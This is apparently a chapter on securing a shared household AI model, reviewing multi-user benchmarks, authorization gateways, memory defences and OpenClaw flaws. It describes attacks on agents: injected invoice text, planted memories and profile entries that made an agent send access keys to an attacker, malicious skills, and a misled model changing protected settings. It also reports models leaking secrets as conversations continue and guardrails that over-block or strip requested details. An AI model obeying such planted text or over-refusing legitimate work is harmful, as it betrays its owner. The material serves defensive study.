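These scores understate how well the models make any single decision. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 followed all six winning instructions 67.9% of the time. If it had the same independent chance p of following each instruction, then p⁶ = 0.679 and p is about 0.94. Some of the automatic checks were also faulty. A person who reviewed 100 of the generated checks judged 81 faithful, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score of at least 80% is attainable, but a task can contain more than one such check, so the highest attainable score may be lower.

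Accuracy fell as the number of levels rose. The programming tasks came in three versions, with 6, 8 and 12 levels, each with six winning instructions. From the 6-level version to the 12-level one, Qwen3.5-9B lost 6.8 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 24.1. But the 6-level version had no conflicts, while the 12-level one had almost ten per task. The experiment shows that models have trouble resolving many conflicts at once, but it can't show whether twelve levels would be harder than four with the same number of conflicts. This matters to Nora because she has only four levels.

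Newer models did not clearly do better. Claude Opus 5 passed 50.4% of the programming tasks and Opus 4.6 passed 51.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 52.5% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.9%. The newer two ran with a different randomness setting, so small gaps mean little. More reasoning helped, raising GPT-5.4's pass rate from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the high setting.

The most worrying result for an access rule is that irrelevant details changed the outcome. When the researchers shifted the privilege numbers by up to three without changing their order, 8% to 17% of results switched between pass and fail in five of the six models they tested.

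The tags' reliability also depends on the software that writes them. If Imran could put a high-privilege marker in his own message, the model might treat his words as Nora's, so the gateway has to remove or neutralise any markers that arrive from outside. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the software around a model can also present low-trust text to it as if it had higher authority.

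### Several people talking to one model

Programming style is a long way from a household, so a test with people in it is more informative. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with several users as a problem of choosing one action, a, for all of them:

maximise Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C, Π)

U measures how well the action serves user i, who has private information Cᵢ and authority pᵢ, and w is the weight of that user's interests. F is the set of actions that the policy Π allows, given the shared information C. The assistant must choose from F, so it may not satisfy a lower-ranking person at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one, or reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise. Without this limit, a large enough benefit to Sam and Imran could outweigh Nora's refusal.

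Yang and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called Muses-Bench, set in an invented company. It has three tests:

- **Instruction following.** Several people send requests at once, and the model has to choose which to follow and then carry them out. A chief executive might halt a project that an engineer wants to continue.
- **Access control.** The model guards something like a salary database. It should answer the head of human resources and refuse an engineer who claims false authorization, applies pressure or plays a role.
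- **Coordination.** The model has to find a meeting time for people who may reveal their availability only when it asks.

The score for choosing requests, called F1, penalises both accepting a bad request and rejecting a good one:

F1 = 2 × (correctly accepted) / (accepted + should have accepted)

If four of five requests are valid and the model accepts three of the valid ones and the invalid one, F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. In access control, the privacy score measures how well the model keeps information from unauthorised people, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised ones. The table shows seven of the 26 models, with all scores out of 100.

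| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
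| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The strongest models were good at deciding whose request should take priority. Access control was harder, because refusing everyone protects a secret but fails the people entitled to it. GPT-5.2 never leaked anything, but it scored only 61.2 for answering authorized users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them more reliably but leaked secrets. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came closest to protecting secrets while still answering authorized users.

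Some models also protected privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and by the end it had disclosed something to an unauthorised person in 36% of the conversations. Its score for serving authorised people rose slightly over the same rounds, so it seems to have become more forthcoming with everybody. Gemini 3 Pro's privacy score fell by less than a point, and GPT-5.2's did not fall. Checking only a model's first answer can therefore miss a serious weakness, which Imran could exploit by asking repeatedly.

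Having several people in the conversation was part of the difficulty, but it didn't always make privacy worse. Yang and colleagues reran the access-control conversations on four models, with only one speaker talking to the model in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score then fell by 6.6 points over the conversation instead of 20.2. GPT-5.2, which had leaked nothing in the group conversations, leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker. All four models served authorised people better in one-on-one conversations.

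When the researchers gave the highest authority to the most junior job titles and told the models to ignore the titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while that of the other three models barely changed. Some models evidently defer to seniority, which would be a problem if Imran became Nora's boss, because her assistant should still take its orders from her.

A clearer written policy didn't reliably help. Adding a list of everyone's verified identity and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, had effects ranging from a loss of 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a gain of 7.3 for Qwen3-30B. Removing all lower-authority requests before the model saw them raised GPT-4o mini's score by 15.3 points but lowered Qwen3-30B's by 5.2, though that drop may be due to chance. Filtering simplifies the choice, but it can also remove context the model needs.

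### Moving the decision out of the model

OpenClaw checks identity and limits scope before it relies on the model. Pairing and allowlists determine who can talk to the agent. Lists of permitted groups, tool limits, sandboxes and device permissions restrict where it can act and what it can do, and a setting makes it wait for a mention in group chats.

For Imran's request, the order works well up to a point. He passes the identity step because Nora approved him, so the outcome depends on the scope step. If the agent he reaches has no door tool, it can't open the door for him, however moving his story is. If it has one, the model is the only remaining safeguard.

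OpenAI separates these roles in a similar way for agents that work for days at a time. It calls the program around the model a harness, which serves as the gateway. Claw Times, reporting on OpenAI's developer documentation, says the harness runs the agent's loop, calls the model, routes its requests to tools and handles approvals. A separate sandbox reads and writes files and runs commands. Developers can therefore keep logins, billing, audit logs and human review in the trusted control plane and give the sandbox only narrow credentials. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a service that uses this design, in which OpenAI hosts the harness and the developer chooses where the agent's code runs.

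Suppose a malicious web page gets Nora's agent to run a program that looks for her bank password. In this design, the program searches the sandbox, but the password isn't there. The agent can still request a payment through the harness, but the harness can require Nora's approval first. The separation protects the approval process and the stored secrets, but it doesn't ensure that a permitted request is sensible.

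For agents that companies build in their ChatGPT workspaces, OpenAI requires human approval by default before an agent changes anything in an app. The builder can change that setting and restrict the values an agent may send. For example, a limit on a payment tool could reject any amount over £200, regardless of the model's output.

Dots have a separate check before they act, alongside the owner's Custom Rules. How well any such check works depends partly on the information it uses. Fixed code can compare an amount with a limit, and the wording of a message can't change the result. A second model can detect a payment that makes no sense, but it may make the same mistake as the first model if it is given the same misleading invoice.

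### Authority that can only shrink

A check on the sender's tier can't catch a misleading invoice. If Nora asks the assistant to pay the plumber and text in his invoice makes the model pay ten times too much, the payment still passes the check.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds a check based on what the person has just asked for. A program, which may use a model, turns the request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may touch, their maximum effect and an expiry time. The gateway derives the certificate only from the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the assistant's own memory may inform the model's plan but can't add anything to the certificate.

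The central rule is that a certificate may reduce authority but never add to it. The gateway first works out what the standing permissions allow and then removes whatever the certificate doesn't cover. Applied to Nora's household, with a tier for each person, this becomes an intersection:

allowed = what the assistant can do ∩ what the person's tier allows ∩ what the request calls for

Suppose the assistant can read the calendar, send mail, make payments and unlock the door, and Sam's permissions cover only the calendar and the door. He writes, "Let the plumber in at three." A correct certificate contains only the door. If the model wrongly adds payments, the intersection of the certificate and Sam's permissions still contains only the door. But if Sam asks what Nora is doing on Friday and the model wrongly writes a certificate for the door, the intersection contains the door, and the assistant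 may unlock it. The rule limits every mistake to Sam's permissions, but it limits the assistant to his request only if the certificate is correct. Zhu and Wang make the same distinction in their proofs.

The gateway applies the certificate twice. First, it shows the model only the tools that the request needs. Then it checks the details of each call, because a permitted tool can still do too much. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user asks for a new entry with the amount 23.50, and the gateway rejects a call that contains 2350. The gateway can refuse a call, ask the user to clarify, prepare a draft, calculate the effects in advance, ask for confirmation or carry out the call. It never carries out risky or doubtful requests immediately.

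If Nora writes "Pay the plumber £140", her certificate can limit the payment to that amount. If she writes only "Pay the plumber's invoice", the amount has to come from the invoice, which isn't a trusted source, so the assistant should show her the figure before paying.

A very small simulated test compared three defenses against seven attacks or ambiguous requests, assuming that something had already turned the model against the user. Instructions to the model prevented none of the seven unsafe actions, hiding unnecessary tools prevented five, and checking the details of each call prevented all seven. The assumption of a hostile model makes the first result inevitable, but comparing the other two shows why hiding tools isn't enough.

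Zhu and Wang also ran 306 trials with real models writing the certificates and planning the actions. None ended in a completed unsafe action, but the gateway wrongly accepted something in 9% to 27% of the cases involving an attack or a mismatch, depending on the model. All of these were drafts awaiting approval. Drafts are much safer than payments, but a bad draft is still dangerous because people approve nearly every prompt.

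It is also hard to tell how much the certificates contributed to the perfect record. In a separate test of 176 invented tasks, the standing permissions and draft system also prevented every unsafe action without certificates, by turning actions into drafts. The certificates helped there by hiding tools and rejecting bad proposals before they became drafts. An assistant that relied on this method would be only as precise as its certificates. Stricter rules for rewriting them eliminated the remaining bad drafts from the real-model trials, but Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after seeing the failures, and the assistant then completed considerably less legitimate work.

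### A separate worker for each person

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) combines code checks with separate conversations so that one assistant can serve people at several levels. The system has four modules. Suppose Sam and Imran both ask about Nora's plans for Thursday, when she has a hospital appointment.

The Gatekeeper runs before any model does. It uses the stored policy to look up each person's authority and the protected items they may receive, and it ignores anything they claim in the conversation. Under this policy, Sam may be told about the appointment but Imran may not.

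The Mediator turns the policy into a plan for each person, such as "grant" for Sam and "refuse with an alternative" for Imran. The plan also includes any relevant requirements from the people with the highest authority.

Each person's Worker is a separate model call. Imran's Worker receives his messages, the shared information and his plan, but not Sam's conversation. Text that Imran writes therefore can't steer the answer Sam gets.

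The ComplianceChecker uses code to examine each reply. If Imran's reply contains a protected item, the checker replaces it with a refusal. If a reply breaks an instruction about form, such as a word limit, the checker reports the failure so that the model can try again.

Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on the access-control and instruction-following parts of Muses-Bench. The privacy score was 1.000 with all four. With DeepSeek, the system raised privacy from 0.926 to 1.000 and utility from 0.597 to 0.989. With a GPT model, utility rose from 0.257 to only 0.589, so many authorised people still didn't get an answer. When instructions conflicted, the system raised the share carried out correctly from 87.0% to 97.4% with DeepSeek and from 30.9% to 78.1% with GPT.

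The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark and the ComplianceChecker use the same fixed list of protected words and values. The benchmark counts a leak when a reply contains an item on the list, and the ComplianceChecker blocks any such reply, so the system could hardly score below 1.000. If the protected item were "St Mary's, 14:30", a reply saying that Nora was seeing a doctor after lunch would pass both the checker and the test.

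Before this final check, DeepSeek's Workers had a privacy score of 0.932, hardly better than the ordinary assistant's 0.926. Separate conversations and individual plans therefore did little to stop DeepSeek from leaking, and nearly all of the improvement in privacy came from the word search. The rise in utility is better evidence for the rest of the design, because a word search can't make a model more helpful.

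The checker also applied the same tests of form as the benchmark and let the model correct its answers. These corrections added 1.8 to 7.9 percentage points when the instructions didn't conflict. The GPT model gained 48.9 points in total, so most of its improvement must have come from elsewhere in the system. Fan and colleagues present fixed rules outside the model as a guarantee, but that guarantee holds only for exact strings, and most of Nora's secrets don't take that form.

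### One gateway or several

OpenClaw's developers would not set up the assistant for Nora's household this way. They want people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate operating system accounts. Designs like Harness-MU are meant to serve everyone from one system and keep them apart with rules.

By default, an OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every other agent on its gateway, including other people's transcripts, and can send messages to them. Giving Imran his own agent on Nora's gateway would not keep him out of her conversations unless she also changed these settings. She can restrict an agent to its own sessions, but the developers recommend this for agents with different roles and still advise separate gateways for hostile users.

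OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly warns developers that code written by an agent can reach the files, credentials and network available in its environment, and recommends separate environments for users who must not share data.

The argument for separate gateways rests mainly on limiting what each agent can reach, so it doesn't depend on experiments. If Imran's agent has no credential for the door, no conversation can make it open the door. Yang and colleagues found that several good models leaked more as conversations continued, which supports the concern about relying on a model to withhold information. But their comparison of one speaker with several doesn't test separate gateways, because the model still had the protected information when it was alone with the attacker, whereas a separate gateway for Imran wouldn't have it.

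Harness-MU is evidence that rules in code can make a shared assistant both safer and more useful than a model left to judge for itself. That is a rather weak baseline, and the system beat it partly by separating people even though they shared the assistant. Fan and colleagues measured text replies, not the actions of an agent with bank credentials and control of a front door, and their simulated attackers had no way to attack the gateway itself.

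With separate assistants, however, someone has to run and update several gateways, and the assistants can't easily use each other's information. Coordination is one of the main reasons to share an assistant, but sharing didn't make it easier for the models in Muses-Bench. Their success rate at arranging meetings was 15 to 32 percentage points higher when one organiser spoke for everyone than when participants spoke for themselves, with the same calendars and constraints.

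The best arrangement for Nora probably differs by person. Imran only needs to know when she is free, so she could give him a small separate assistant with a token that reveals only when she is busy. Whatever he persuaded it to do, it couldn't reach her mail. Sam needs access to the door and the weekly shop, and he isn't trying to attack her. He could have his own assistant with its own key to the lock, or share hers if the gateway checks each action against his tier. A form that takes messages would serve Colin as well as an assistant would.

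### What strictness costs

An assistant could pass most of these security tests by refusing. The benchmark in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a failure. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes Fo, one of the assistants they tested. Each assistant ran errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends, with a simulated user who answered its questions.

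Every trap in the benchmark has a matched control that differs in one detail and requires the assistant to act, so an assistant that passes the traps by always holding back fails the controls. In a typical trap, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they haven't approved, and the assistant should ask before sending it. In the control, the user has approved the draft, and the assistant must send it. In a privacy trap, the assistant might repeat a personal detail to a group when it should keep that detail private. In the control, the recipient needs the detail, and the assistant should share it.

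| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Controls passed | User's replies per control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instructions | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.06 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.42 |
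| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | Not recorded |

Fo's guardrails are checks that can hold or change a message before it goes out. With them on, the assistant still tried to send much the same unwanted emails, but the guardrails held them and the assistant asked the user first. This supports putting checks outside the model, because the outcome improved even though the model's judgment did not.

The guardrails halved the number of trap runs with a violation, from 20 to 10. They also coincided with nine more failures on the controls, 38 instead of 29. That rise is small enough to be chance, but one would expect some increase. Traps are also much rarer in ordinary life than in a benchmark. If one request in a hundred were a trap, the guardrails would prevent about six violations in 10,000 requests. If the two-point rise in failures on the controls is real and applies to all other requests, they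 would also cause about 200 failures to act. The true figure would be lower, because the controls are deliberately close to traps and most requests aren't. Still, Nora might reasonably accept many small delays to avoid one email to the wrong person, and fewer to avoid a slightly awkward calendar entry.

The assistant's questions also burden the user. On the controls, where the answer was always yes, Fo's user replied about four times in every ten runs, compared with one or two for most of the basic assistants. Nearly all of this came from Fo's instructions, since the figure was almost the same without the guardrails. The count is approximate because the simulated user also replied to reports that weren't questions.

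We should treat Fo's lead over the others cautiously, since its makers designed the test, ran it and reviewed the violations. OpenClaw also had fewer tools, which explains some of the errands it failed to complete. Comparing Fo with and without its guardrails is more informative, because the tools and the underlying model were the same.

The guardrails also had a drawback that the main scores did not reflect. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or a property's address. These removals did not change any grades, but Olieslagers and colleagues note that the recipient sometimes lacked information they needed. If Nora asks her assistant to send a hotel her arrival date, it would be better for the gateway to hold the message and prompt her about the date than to delete the date and send the rest.

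## Changing the binding or the tiers without the owner's consent

If Colin can change the binding record or someone's tier, the assistant's checks can work as designed and still let him in.

### One bad payment or one bad record

Suppose Colin tricks Nora's assistant into paying him £140. Nora loses the money, but she will probably see the payment on her statement, and Colin needs a new trick if he wants more. Now suppose he replaces her Telegram ID in the binding record with his own. Under the illustrative rule for combining tiers with evidence, his effective tier rises from min(0, 2) = 0 to min(3, 2) = 2, which lets him make payments and unlock the door without another trick.

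The loss also grows with time. If Colin makes r harmful requests a day that cost h each, and Nora takes T days to find out, she loses about

r × h × T

instead of h. Three payments of £140 a day for ten days come to £4,200. T may well be long, because the log attributes every request to Nora. She may also have trouble stopping him, since her own Telegram ID no longer matches the record and the assistant will treat her as a stranger. If Colin has registered his own passkey too, step-up checks go to his phone and he approves them himself.

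Raising somebody's tier causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If Imran moves from tier 1 to tier 2 without Nora's agreement, the gateway will open the door whenever he asks and record his requests as authorized.

An attacker can gain trust without the owner's consent in three ways. Altering the stored record makes the gateway identify the wrong person as Nora. Altering the assistant's memory or profile files leaves the gateway's lists intact but makes the model treat Colin as somebody Nora trusts. Stealing Nora's credential lets Colin send requests as Nora without changing any record. Nora would have to restore the record, delete the false memory or cancel the credential, and each repair fixes only one of these problems.

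### Errors in OpenClaw's lists

Suppose Nora opened an OpenClaw channel to everyone and left the separate list of command owners empty. On channels meant to reserve certain commands for the owner, versions before 2026.4.21 could then treat everyone the open allowlist admitted as an owner. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44991* (2026), non-owners could run those commands, including the one for configuration. GitLab's entry for the same flaw, *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026), adds that the flaw alone didn't give them owner-only tools, access to the host machine or administrator rights on the gateway.

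OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026) describes a related error. An "everyone" entry in the owner list also took effect outside the channel it was meant for, so people who sent commands through the web chat or OpenClaw's internal paths could act as the owner.

Other errors let people edit the allowlists. OpenClaw distinguishes write permission, which lets a connected program send chat messages, from administrator permission. GitLab's *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) reports that the command for editing allowlists didn't check for administrator permission, although similar commands did. A program with only write permission could therefore permanently add a sender. The error lasted from version 2026.1.20 to 2026.3.24, about two months judging by the version numbers. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes a very similar flaw that also affected the allowlists for group chats. In April, GitLab's *GHSA-vc32-h5mq-453v*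 (2026) reported that an approved sender who wasn't the owner could attempt to change the allowlist of a different channel. For example, if Nora had approved Imran on Telegram, he could have tried to admit a friend on WhatsApp.

The most serious of these errors let the model change settings that the developers meant to protect. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the gateway's configuration, but only in the owner's sessions. Even there, the developers don't trust the model with every setting, so they kept a list of those it couldn't change. They didn't extend the list as quickly as the program gained new settings. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a misled model could make lasting changes to the operator's policies, how the gateway ran commands and where it forwarded credentials.

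| Error | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Open sender list used to decide who is owner | Low (2.3) or medium (4.3) | 2026.4.21 |
| Owner status carried across channels | Medium (6.0) | 2026.4.25 |
| Allowlist edits without administrator permission (two entries) | Medium (6.5) and high (7.1) | 2026.3.24 |
| Outdated list of protected settings | High | 2026.4.23 |

The scores run from 0 to 10. The first flaw is rated low in one database and medium in the other because OSV and GitLab used different versions of the same scoring system. A score of 2.3 looks too low for a flaw that let strangers use the configuration command, though it did so only under an unusual combination of settings.

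In each case, somebody who could send a message, or a model acting on one, could change who or what the assistant trusted. Nora has to decide whether Sam may write to the assistant and whether he may decide who else may write to it. Most people would allow the first but not the second, so the gateway has to store the two permissions separately and check the right one. OpenClaw's developers expect everyone on a gateway to trust each other, but the GitLab entry treats the missing administrator check as a flaw because OpenClaw's rules already separated the two permissions.

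The developers replaced the outdated list of protected settings with a list of settings the model may change. The new list has only a few entries, such as the settings for the model's prompt and for when it answers in group chats, and the gateway rejects every other change. If the developers add ten settings, three of them sensitive, and forget to update the list, the model can't change any of the ten, whereas under the old list it could have changed all of them, including the sensitive ones. Blocking the seven harmless settings is inconvenient, but somebody will notice and report it.

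### False memories about whom to trust

A false memory can do similar damage without touching any of these lists. Wang and Tu's team, not to be confused with the researchers who cloned voices to attack smart speakers, tested this in April 2026. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, used a working OpenClaw assistant with access to Gmail, local files and Stripe, a payment service that they ran in test mode. They divide what the assistant keeps between sessions into three parts:

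- **Capability** is its collection of skills, which are add-ons that may include programs.
- **Identity** covers its persona, its operating rules and the owner's profile.
- **Knowledge** is its long-term memory of facts, preferences and habits.

Identity is the part closest to the binding because it includes the profile that names the owner. But an impostor could benefit just as much from a false memory that Imran always approves the plumber's invoices.

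The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to an attacker, refunding every recent customer and deleting the assistant's own workspace. They tested each model on 88 cases, 12 with nothing planted and 76 with false or malicious material in one of the three parts. In most cases the harmful request came in a later session than the planted material. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives average success rates over five runs, in per cent.

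| Model | Nothing planted | Capability | Identity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 33.1 | 44.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the assistant's design and not from a particular model. Tampering at least doubled the success rate in almost every case, and more than tripled it for the most resistant model, which supports their conclusion. But the success rate still varied greatly between models. False identity entries worked 85% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 33% on Opus 4.6. The makers of all four models tested have since released newer ones.

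In one identity case, a false entry in the owner's profile listed an attacker's address as the owner's backup location. When later asked to back up the access keys, the agent sent them to the attacker. Wang and colleagues report that it still handled the keys as sensitive data but treated the destination as approved. Without the false entry, it refused the same request. A more careful model would have the same difficulty, because it is supposed to look up the owner's details in the profile.

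Capability attacks often bypass the model's judgment. Opus 4.6 followed harmful text in a skill's description in only 3.3% of runs, but it ran harmful programs that came with the skill every time. GPT-5.4 sometimes read such programs and refused to run them. A program that can delete the assistant's workspace could probably also edit an allowlist stored on the same machine, so a harmful skill could change the binding record too.

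Depending on the model, the agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the planted false knowledge and between 65% and 96% of the false identity entries. The test messages reached the agents through Telegram, so the gateway had already let them in. The figures are therefore a better guide to what Imran, or someone who borrowed Sam's phone, could do than to what Colin could do from outside.

Text can also enter memory without an explicit request. Shapira and colleagues explain that before OpenClaw compresses a long conversation, it prompts the agent to save important information, so a remark by Imran might become a lasting note. Their case study 10 examines what they call agent corruption. The failures across their case studies included a partial system takeover and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another.

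### What the defences cost

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of making Sonnet 4.5 more careful. They added safety facts to its memory, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible. They added rules to its instructions, such as a requirement to confirm before acting on outside systems. They also installed a security skill with a checklist for use before each action. The figures are again attack success rates in per cent.

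| Defence | Nothing planted | Capability | Identity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3 | 76.9 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Safety rules in instructions | 13.3 | 75.4 | 49.2 | 55.0 |
| Checklist before actions | 1.7 | 63.8 | 9.2 | 17.5 |

The checklist worked best, but only if the software loaded it at the start of each session. Installing it without loading it hardly helped, because the agent didn't open it on its own. No defence did much against malicious programs, which run without going through the model.

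The researchers didn't measure how much these three defences reduce the agent's usefulness. They counted any pause for confirmation as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would have had a perfect score. Some of the checklist's success may come from the agent asking for confirmation more often, and people approve nearly all such requests.

They did measure how a fourth defence, file protection, affected legitimate changes. This defence is an instruction to the agent to be cautious about changing its own memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. On average across the four models, it cut the share of malicious changes that the agents made from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the share of legitimate changes, such as noting a contact's details, from 100% to about 6%. With file protection, Sonnet 4.5 made a larger share of the malicious changes (16.8%)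 than of the legitimate ones (13.2%).

Wang and colleagues see a basic conflict here between safety and an assistant's ability to learn. The conflict is real, but the 6% figure probably makes it look worse than it is. The test measured whether the agent changed the file, so an update waiting for Nora's approval would seem to count as a failure, even if she would have approved it a minute later. The agent also had to tell good updates from bad ones by their content, which would be hard even for Nora if she didn't know who had written them, because the researchers had made the bad ones plausible.

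### Recording whose words support a memory

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the assistant that information. It addresses what other researchers call authority laundering, in which a memory acquires authority that its source never had. For example, the plumber's invoice might say that Nora has approved his firm for automatic payments. An assistant that summarises what it reads can easily turn the true memory "The invoice says Nora approved this" into the false memory "Nora approved this".

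In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the content of the emails, web pages and documents that the assistant reads, and may also be another user of a shared memory. The attacker knows how the system works but can't write to the memory directly, alter anyone else's messages or forge the record of which channel a text came through. SAFE-Mem relies on that record, so it offers no protection against a gateway that misidentifies the sender.

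The system extracts individual claims from each input and gives every claim three labels. The *kind* is what the claim would do if the assistant adopted it. There are five kinds, ordered by how far they bind the assistant:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

The *authority* is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish. Nora's own messages can establish anything up to a permission. Emails and web pages can establish only descriptions. In a conversation, what another person says can establish an attribute, meaning a fact about somebody. The *scope* is the person over whom that authority holds, so Sam can establish that he is a vegetarian but not that Nora is. With κ for kind and α for authority, a claim c serves at the lower of the two levels:

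λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

| Source and claim | Kind | Authority | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora: "Sam may approve the plumber's bills" | Permission | Permission | Permission |
| Invoice: "Nora has approved automatic payments" | Permission | Description | Description |
| Sam, in a conversation: "I'm a vegetarian" | Attribute | Attribute, for Sam only | Attribute, for Sam only |
| Nora: "Imran likes morning meetings" | Description | Permission | Description |

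When Nora makes a request, a model that receives only her words determines what level of claim the request needs and whom it concerns. Before selecting the most relevant memories, the software removes every claim that is too weak. It also removes claims that cover the wrong person, unless a description is enough. The plumber's claim is therefore available if Nora asks what the invoice said about payments, but it never reaches the model that answers her if she asks the assistant to handle the bill under her existing permissions.

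Two further rules stop claims from gaining authority later. If the assistant derives a claim from several inputs, the claim gets the authority of the weakest input, and the same rule applies to the assistant's own answers when it saves them to memory. Only an explicit request from Nora to remember something can raise a claim's level. The software also checks each tool call. It refuses a payment if the account number doesn't appear in Nora's request and comes only from memories below the required level.

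Li and colleagues tested the system with four models on a benchmark of memory attacks. Attack success is the percentage of cases in which the assistant endorsed or acted on the planted memory in its answer. Recall is the percentage of cases in which the assistant later honoured an explicit request to remember something. The table also includes TMA-NM, a stricter defence that withholds everything derived from outside material.

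| Model | Attack success: no defence | SAFE-Mem | TMA-NM | Recall: no defence | SAFE-Mem | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 75.9 | 86.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 71.5 | 84.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 2.0 |

The stricter defence was usually a little safer, but its assistant forgot almost everything its user had asked it to remember, because such requests usually arrived with an email or a document. SAFE-Mem keeps these requests by separating the user's sentences from the document's. This is a much better trade-off than file protection, although the two studies used different attacks and their percentages aren't comparable.

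SAFE-Mem doesn't try to recognise malicious text. With GPT-4o-mini, it stored the planted memory in 57.6% of attack cases, but the memory reached the model that answered the later request in only 2.8%. The researchers also rewrote every attack to exploit their own design, for instance by signing a document in the owner's name. The best rewrite raised attack success by 20 percentage points on an undefended Claude Haiku 5.5, but none raised it by more than 1.4 points on any of the three models protected by SAFE-Mem.

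Some of the improvement in recall comes from SAFE-Mem's better way of storing memories rather than its security checks. On a separate test of long conversations, GPT-5.6-terra answered 50.2% of questions correctly with an ordinary memory, 61.3% with SAFE-Mem and 64.9% with SAFE-Mem's storage but no checks, so the checks lowered the score by about three and a half points. Without the checks, the improved storage made GPT-4o-mini more vulnerable to planted claims than an ordinary memory did, presumably because it was better at finding those claims too.

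The shared-memory test is the most relevant to a household. The attacker, a legitimate user of a medical-records assistant, planted memories that would make it fetch the wrong patient's records for another user. With SAFE-Mem, the assistant still drafted the wrong query for 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the check on tool calls blocked all of those queries. Without the scope label, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have used, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem. The percentages suggest that the test used only about 30 attack questions, so it could easily have missed a low failure rate.

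Even with SAFE-Mem, when a document only suggested something about the user, the assistant stated it as fact in roughly half of the cases. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored the answers and agreed with human labels on only 83.5% of a sample, so small differences between defences mean little. And if a web page persuades Nora to say "remember that this firm handles our bills", SAFE-Mem will store the claim with her authority.

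### Using the owner's own credential

All this protection fails if Colin writes from Nora's account, because SAFE-Mem then records his words as hers. Meta's Muse had a flaw that made this possible.

On 21 September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a flaw in Muse's Mac app, which Meta had released four days earlier. According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), malware already running under the owner's account on the Mac could capture the token that signs in to Muse. With the token, Wardle could read the account's chat history, give the assistant orders and reach other devices signed in to the same account. He had Muse on his own iPhone report its exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but didn't send them on its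 own.

Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day* that Meta removed the setting responsible from the released app within a day, and that Wardle confirmed the fix. David Singleton of Meta said the flaw was local and couldn't be exploited remotely, which was accurate because an attacker first needed to run software on the owner's Mac. But Wardle pointed out that a stranger could trick an owner into running that software, so this requirement wouldn't protect Nora much if she fell for the trick.

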